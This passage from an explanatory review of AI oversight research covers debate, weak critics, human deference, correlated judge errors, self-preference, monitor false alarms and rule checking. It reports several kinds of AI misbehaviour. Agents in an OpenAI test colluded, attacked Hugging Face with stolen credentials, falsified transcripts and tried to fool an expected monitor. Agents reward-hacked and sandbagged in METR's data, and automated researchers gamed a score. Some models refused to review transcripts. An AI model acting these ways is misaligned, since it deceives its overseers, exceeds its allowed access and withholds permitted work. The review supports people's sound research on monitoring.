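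Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) reports a compatible result on six tasks that cover several languages and include images. Two expert models argued only when they favoured different answers, and a weaker judge chose between them. The judge did better than single-expert baselines.

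### A hint instead of a verdict

A weak overseer may be able to help a stronger model without judging its work. For example, a reader who cannot solve a physics problem may still notice that the solution never uses one of the numbers in the question. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The comment only had to suggest a useful direction for the revision.

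Comments from a model with 3.8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions. The smaller model could solve only 40% of a set of 60 mathematics competition problems, but its comments raised the number the larger model solved from 43 to 45.

These gains may partly come from giving the strong model a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test how much it would improve by revising its answer without a comment. But they found that the quality of the comments mattered. Given 16 attempts at each science question, the strong model got at least one right answer 83.8% of the time alone and 90.4% with the weak model's comments. When they deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 83.3%. The strong model's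 accuracy would reach these figures only if someone could recognise the right answer among the 16.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received a useful comment. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, with a different pair of models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept only comments that led to a correct revised answer, so the method needed an answer key as well as a weak critic.

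Hints work best when the strong model is trying to give a good answer and has overlooked something. The strong model decides what to do with each hint, so a model with an unwanted aim could ignore the inconvenient ones. A weak critic that only gives hints can improve a strong model's work, but it cannot replace an overseer that can reject that work.

### People who defer to the model

People face the same difficulty when they check a model that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This suggested that ordinary people might learn to spot a model's mistakes by questioning it carefully.

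Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a simpler explanation, that many people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they did not. On general knowledge questions, people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 compared with 5.6, and 3.6 compared with 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment).

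Such a strategy can produce good results without real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 65. A model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 70, the expected score is 30 + 0.75 × 70, or 82.5. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the combination does no better than the model alone.

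The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. On a reading task in the same experiment, conversation length made no difference. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference probably contributed to the good results, but they conclude that deference provides no meaningful oversight of more capable models.

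They also ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people questioned an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, so they would have done better to accept all the model's answers. Some also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

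In the other experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and the best two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

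After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think people may have taken confirmation of any one claim as support for the whole answer. The effect remained in the later part of the experiment, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The models are now old and the methods were simple, so the results do not show that better forms of assistance would fail. But they suggest that reviewers should form a view before seeing the model's verdict, especially where the human check is supposed to be independent.

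### Chains of overseers

If a weak overseer cannot handle a much stronger model, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how well such a chain would work. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and they give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H:

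chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. An overseer that is 400 points behind has a chance of 1/11, or about 9%.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking based on users' preferences. They expected small improvements in general ability not to help a model that is too weak to play or one that already plays perfectly. Between these extremes, they expected the rating to rise in a roughly straight line as general ability increases. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game broadly followed this pattern.

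Engels and colleagues then measured how models did in four oversight games and calculated the chance of successful oversight when the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
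| Backdoor code | Notice that someone has hidden a malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

These figures already assume a chain with the best number of steps. A judge that picks a debater at random wins half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

Greater ability affects the chances of successful oversight differently in different games. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters gained almost nothing, which is what one would want from a method of oversight. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped attackers much more than reviewers. Stronger attackers gained mostly by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working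 backdoors were no better hidden.

Every step in a chain has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the game is easier for the overseer, which gives it a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose also that the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game.

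| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 points behind | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 400 points ahead | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 500 points ahead | 95% | 65% |

Smaller steps help here until the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Without the 600-point advantage, a single step has a 1% chance of success and a chain of four steps has a 0.3% chance. Adding steps does not create an advantage for the overseer, so a chain works only when the task itself favours the overseer.

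Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them. Their calculation assumes that each model that passes can be trusted to oversee the next and that failures at different steps are unrelated. Burns and colleagues came closer to testing a real chain, though they tested whether labels stay good along the chain, and no model was trying to cheat. They placed two models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the strongest student. The extra steps clearly improved results on chess puzzles, helped only slightly on language tasks, and did not help at all with predicting people's preferences.

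Developers would also have to repeat the process with new models. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that seven rounds in a row succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### Work that a program can check exactly

A checker that follows fixed rules does not have to become more capable as models improve. For example, Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical proofs, has a proof checker that tests every step against the rules of logic. A persuasive argument has no effect on this checker because it is not a language model.

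In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still have to check the formal statement themselves, but it is tiny compared with the proof.

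Computer programs are an intermediate case, because tests are exact but usually incomplete. Elasky and colleagues chose a collection of programming problems with improved tests, because some wrong programs had passed the original tests. In another collection, their debates exposed mismatches between the problem statements and the tests. Language models can therefore help people repair an exact checker as well as replace one.

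Checking only the final answer may also miss faults in the reasoning. When Elasky and colleagues tried debates on olympiad mathematics, models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. This happened even on problems from the previous few months, so the models are less likely to have memorised the answers. Lean would have rejected such steps, but a program that compares final answers doesn't check them.

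Anthropic's automated researchers, whose task was to help a strong model learn from a weak teacher, found ways to exploit an exact score. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the teacher. In a task to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The server had measured accuracy correctly, but higher accuracy did not always mean better learning from a weak teacher.

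Anthropic chose this problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment research is much less neat. Much ordinary work is also less neat. In the web shop, a programmer could state formally that every order leads to exactly one charge, for the amount shown at checkout. A proof checker could then confirm that the program follows this rule, however complicated the program. It would be far harder to write a rule for whether a reply to an angry customer was fair, or whether an agent had a good reason to open someone's file.

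Companies can still specify part of such a task. The web shop's owner could set an exact limit on refunds and leave a language model to judge whether each refund was reasonable. The more a company specifies, the less it has to trust the overseer model. But the model will be left with the questions that nobody could write exact rules for, so its record on code and mathematics may be a poor guide to how well it answers them.

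## Do the overseer and the overseen model fail together?

Where nobody can write an exact rule, an overseer model has to use its own judgement, which may be wrong in the same cases as the agent's. Suppose the web shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but its agent counts from the day of the order. An overseer that misreads the rule in the same way will approve the agent's decisions to refuse refunds that customers are owed.

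How often the two models fail together depends on how strongly their mistakes correlate. Researchers have found such correlations, but mostly on exam-style questions rather than on the work of agents.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

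error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. By chance, they would both be wrong on about 10 questions and both right on about 810, so they would agree on about 82%. If they are both wrong on 50, they are both right on 850, so they agree on 90%. Their error consistency is then (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44.

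Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer. Two models that are both almost undecided between A and B therefore count as similar even if they choose differently. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

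One experiment tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. The 39 models also took the same questions as a multiple-choice test, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, with 51% against 41%.

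In a study by Goel and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the effect remained after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The judges also favored similar models from other developers, so choosing a judge from a different developer is not enough to avoid the effect.

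To test whether models' mistakes become more similar as capability grows, one study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Because all the models are now old, the result is a reason to measure how similar current models are, but it doesn't estimate that similarity.

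In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Collection of test results | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if they picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

An overseer that would also get a task wrong may still object to the agent's answer if its own wrong answer is different. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and the overseer would also have gone wrong on 50 of those tasks. If it would have given the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those 50, then 30 of the agent's mistakes would look right to it. If both models picked at random among three wrong answers on each task, the number would be about 17.

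Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, models from the same developer gave identical wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2 points in Helm. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a basic design added about 8 points, and models of similar size also agreed more often. More accurate models shared more errors even when their developers, designs and sizes differed. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

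Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, and found that the strong model gained more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. Some of the gain came from questions that the weak model got right but the strong model got wrong even when trained on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model answered 42% of these questions correctly. A weak supervisor that knows different things may therefore be more useful than one that knows only part of what the strong model knows.

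### Whether judges favour their own work

A judge is most obviously similar to the model it oversees when it marks its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. They took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

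A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore tested judges on mathematics, coding and factual questions with known answers. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the strongest judges were usually correct when they chose their own (about 95% of the time in mathematics). But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. An overseer is needed for the cases in which the model has made a mistake, so a good overall record gives little reassurance.

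Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and another model got right.
2. Measure how strongly the judge favours its own wrong answer over the right one.
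3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer, and measure again.
4. Count only the difference as self-preference.

On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better answer, only 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Several larger models still showed a clear bias. Asking judges to reason in writing first had reduced the bias in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but it had inconsistent effects under this stricter test.

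The remedy for a wrong answer that gets past the judge depends on why the judge missed it. A judge from another developer should avoid self-preference, but it will not help much with a question that is too hard for both judges. Not every judge favours its own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on one set of questions, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% below to 90% above what other judges gave. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three outside models to estimate the true quality of answers, found that writing style and the data used in later training also affect the bias.

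A monitor may also be lenient because of where an action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions in two settings. In one, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared as part of the model's earlier output, and the user then asked how risky or correct it was. Models rated actions as safer and more correct in the second setting, especially when they had actually produced them. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

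In one coding test, the chance that a monitor rated a working program above a faulty one was 99% when it did the rating in a new conversation. It fell to 92% when the monitor rated its own program in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the program in a single reply. In another test, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files.

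Developers can overlook this problem because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced, where the bias is weak or absent. The same monitor may do worse when it checks its own work. A company that uses one model for both jobs can easily remedy this by having the model review the action in a new conversation.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

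In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit particular flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

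An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents assigned to those programs looked for other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that this was outside their task. They expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they spent days trying to fool it, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

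The investigators spread their six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the total to 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one a day. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed large teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model), which OpenAI provided free.

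GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. An internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest, but the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment beyond the credits and said they stood by their conclusions.

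The analysis went wrong in one episode, in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern. It argued that the attacker had obtained approval from "the board", which was the message board on which the agents were organising the attack, and might have believed that the repository's owner approved too.

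Wijk and colleagues list three limitations of relying on these analysts:

- The analysts made mistakes that people may not have caught. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A search for altered transcripts found 96 in which agents had falsified small parts of the record, but it missed other cases.
- The analysts' biases probably influenced the investigators' own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its choice of examples may have made the agents look more honest, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were.
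- The analysts might have deceived the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly taken part in unwanted activity with other agents, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected them.

The investigators checked what they could, but the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and short extracts were hard to understand out of context. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

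However, Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the days available. Their report describes the order of events, the agents' motives and how the agents organised themselves. Much of this depends on linking messages across more than a thousand transcripts to the agents that wrote and read them.

Albergotti concludes that using AI against AI "came up short". This fairly describes the analysts' judgement, but less so the investigation, which would have achieved very little without the analysts. The episode supports using an overseer model to find the passages that people should read, but gives much less support to letting the model decide how serious those passages are.

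### Error, sympathy or deception

Three faults could lead an overseer to report that a bad action is fine. The overseer might share the agent's mistake, as with the web shop's refunds. It might have the relevant facts but accept the agent's excuses. Or it might recognise that the action is bad and hide this from the people in charge.

Researchers have measured shared errors across many models, but mostly on tasks other than agents' work. The Hugging Face investigation offers direct evidence of sympathetic reading. The transcript contained the facts about the stolen credentials, but the analysts' account of them was wrong. Nobody noticed an analyst deliberately deceiving the investigators, but this is weaker evidence that none did because the investigators could not check most of the analysts' work.

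The evidence does not establish that the analysts' sympathy came from a model favoring models like itself. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a different model, although from the same developer. Any model that reads millions of tokens of an agent's reasoning might begin to describe events as the agent does. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues do not settle the question either, because the monitors in them rated actions in their own earlier output, while the analysts read other agents' transcripts.

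The investigators could partly reduce many of the problems by changing their instructions to the analysts. This fits poor judgement better than a determined effort to deceive, though a deceptive analyst might also improve if it expected closer checking. A better test would be to give the same transcripts to models from several developers and compare their accounts with those of people who had read them in full. If all the models made similar excuses for the agents, using an analyst from a different developer would not solve the problem.

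### What another model, a panel or a person adds

Estimates vary on how much it helps to take the overseer from another developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

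*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping data, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Some of its judges may have differed only in their instructions, which would help explain the higher correlation within families.

The earlier example of two checks that each miss 10% of bad cases gives a rough estimate of the benefit, if two overseers' misses correlate as strongly as the errors in these studies. With the figures from *SynthAVE*, 5.8% of bad cases get past both overseers if the overseers come from the same family, and 4.1% if they come from different ones. With Kohli's figures, the share falls only from 4.9% to 4.5%. If the misses were unrelated, it would be 1%. Switching developer is therefore sensible where it adds little expense or effort, but a company should not treat the second overseer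 as independent. Neither study tested monitors on agents' transcripts, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

Larger panels soon run into the same limit. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge clearly beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped, and having the judges reason in writing made their errors more alike.

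Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The test was harsh because some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, but the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, although its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Panels can also be useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires trusted labels. A company that wants a panel should probably choose a few judges whose errors it has found to differ, and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere.

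Human review is one candidate for a more independent check. Kohli estimates that ten people count as about four to six independent votes on the same questions, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and people's answers also defined what was correct, so it does not prove that human reviewers are more independent in general. Reviewers may become less independent if they read the overseer's verdict first, since people in earlier experiments tended to defer to a model.

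A small random sample can expose a problem that a large AI analysis has missed. On an earlier visit, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could match only three to a transcript. Much of the relevant record was missing, and analysing the 285 transcripts more carefully could not have made up for that. OpenAI later supplied a larger set, which Wijk and colleagues estimate came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

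A company can apply the same idea to the transcripts its overseer has passed. If people read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong, the share of bad transcripts among those passed is probably below 1%, though that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad transcripts in a million. This estimate holds however strongly the overseer's mistakes correlate with the agent's, provided the readers can recognise bad conduct and the transcripts are accurate.

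## Do AI monitors catch enough, with few enough false alarms?

People also have to deal with the transcripts that a monitor flags, and there can be far too many of them. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, of which 0.1% are bad. A monitor with a 90% catch rate flags 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general:

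share of alarms that are real = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A better catch rate hardly changes this. Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 bad transcripts, 98% of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate matters far more, because good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to one:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Eight-hour days needed to read every alarm, at two minutes each |
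|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% | 212 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 45 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 8 |

The table keeps the catch rate at 90%, but a real monitor usually misses more bad transcripts when set to raise fewer alarms. Common faults are easier to handle because a larger share of the alarms is real. If 10% of the transcripts were bad, two-thirds of the alarms would be real even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

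A monitor can be a good filter even if most of its alarms are false. This one cuts a million transcripts to about 51,000, which include 90% of the bad ones. That may greatly help a research team with a month to review them, but not a single engineer on night duty.

### Testing monitors on transcripts with known answers

To measure how well monitors work, METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in two kinds of behaviour that could spoil its tests of what models can do:

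- In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by exploiting the test or ignoring its rules. One agent had to make a training program run faster, and handed in the original model as if it had trained it.
- In sandbagging, an agent deliberately does worse than it could. It might make mistakes on purpose, or give up early and blame a lack of time.

METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand and found nothing wrong in 1,014 of them. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are good but expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of them, so it tested monitors only on the reviewed ones.

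The 103 cases of reward hacking happened without prompting. METR found them by looking for unusual scores and suspicious words, with some help from models. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and none of the most serious kinds, so most of the sandbagging cases are synthetic. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, then had another model edit the written reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction.

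Each monitor read a transcript in pieces, gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and explained its score. METR estimated that its researchers could cope with a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

With only about 100 cases of reward hacking, sampling error alone means the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The result may also overstate how well the monitors work, because METR could include only the cases that somebody had found. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR's monitor missed a few obvious cases that turned up by other means. In one MALT transcript, an agent tampered with the clock that measured its speed, but the monitor gave the transcript a score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

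The collection is too small to show whether a monitor could achieve a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm in the 1,014 good transcripts. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 good transcripts with no false alarms. People would have to review them all, because if 6% of the supposedly good transcripts were actually bad, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate.

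METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which makes a monitor hard to adjust. A company that wants fewer false alarms would normally raise the score at which a transcript counts as suspicious, but if most false alarms already score 10, raising the threshold won't remove them.

### A year of better models

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect different wording would have helped, but they kept METR's instructions so the results would be comparable. A company that switches its monitor to a newer model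 should check that the new one will review transcripts.

Newer monitors were clearly better at detecting reward hacking but hardly better at detecting sandbagging. This is probably because reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, whereas deliberately poor work can look just like an honest failure, and even a more capable monitor can't find evidence that isn't in the transcript. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from the monitors, their results got worse for sandbagging but hardly changed for reward hacking, although METR had few suitable cases of reward hacking.

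The 80% figure is probably too high for a model that sandbags without being told to. METR says that its prompted examples are often obvious, that real sandbagging could be much subtler, and that nobody should rely on transcript monitors to catch it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared models that hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest models. Further training on a correct example consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so using it as a test would produce false alarms.

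### Counting faults and catching them

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible when catching nearly every case is very important. The harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. A developer can still estimate how common bad behaviour is despite missed cases and false alarms, by correcting for the monitor's error rates.

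The correction works much better for common faults than for rare ones. For example, the monitor from the start of this section might have a false-alarm rate of 5.2% on real traffic, while the developer believes it is 5%. If 10% of transcripts are bad, the corrected estimate is 10.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 0.1% are bad, the estimate is 0.34%, more than three times too high. With 0.1% bad and a real false-alarm rate of 4.9%, the estimate would be below zero.

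For rare faults, the developer can have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts:

base rate = share flagged × share of flagged transcripts that are bad / catch rate

In the original example, the monitor flags 5.085% of the million transcripts. If people read 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, they should find about 18 bad ones, which gives an estimate that about 0.1% of all transcripts are bad. Chance could move that estimate to roughly 0.06% or 0.16%. If they read 1,000 random transcripts from the whole million, they would find one bad transcript on average, and more than a third of the time they would find none.

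The developer no longer needs to know the false-alarm rate, but it still needs to know the catch rate. If it overestimates the catch rate, it will underestimate how common the problem is. UK AISI faced this difficulty when it used a monitor to estimate how often models cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified, but it still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

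### Checking whether an agent followed the rules

Many companies are less worried about sandbagging than about whether an agent follows their own rules, such as never shipping goods before payment. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared two ways of checking this. In one, a model reads the record and decides whether the agent broke a rule. In the other, which they call TRAC, a model only labels events and a logical monitor makes the decision. In the web shop, TRAC would work like this:

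1. Someone writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The rule here is "no shipping until payment".
2. After each of the agent's steps, a model reports which events have just happened, choosing from a fixed list such as "payment confirmed" and "goods shipped".
3. A program updates the status of the rule. If the customer has paid, the agent has satisfied the rule. If the goods have gone out first, the agent has broken it. Otherwise the question stays open until the next step.

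The program works equally well whether payment comes one message or 10,000 messages after the order. Models that judged the whole record on their own became clearly less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew. With TRAC, even small models matched or beat frontier models acting as judges. An extended version, which predicts violations and intervenes before they happen, significantly reduced rule-breaking by agents, and the agents still did their tasks about as well.

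TRAC still depends on the model's labels. If a verdict depends on 50 labels, each with a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Some rules also need rewriting before a program can enforce them. One example in the study is a rule that anyone who receives a valid invoice must eventually pay it. No record can prove that an agent broke this rule, since it might still pay tomorrow, so a company would need to add a deadline. If the rule is to greet customers warmly before doing anything else, a program can check the order, but a model has to decide what counts as warm.

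Judges can also be unreliable on rules that don't involve timing. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models as judges of compliance with requirements such as those of European privacy and AI law. The models ran on a laptop, so that a company could check its compliance without sending any data outside. They answered checklists of yes-or-no questions about 49 cases, each consisting of a request and a model's response. Their answers matched the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

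Putting the same questions in a different order reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points, and some judges gave a verdict that did not match their own written reasoning. The study used few cases and small models, so it is weak evidence of how frontier models would do, but a company can easily repeat the order test with its own judge. It doesn't need to know the correct answers, because a verdict that changes with the order of the questions is unreliable.

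No model was best on every requirement, so Dussert proposes using several judges and sending the cases they disagree on to a person. Each requirement would also have a minimum score, so that a model could not make up for failing on privacy with good results elsewhere. Disagreement is a sensible way to find doubtful cases, but it won't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

### A monitor at work in Claude Code

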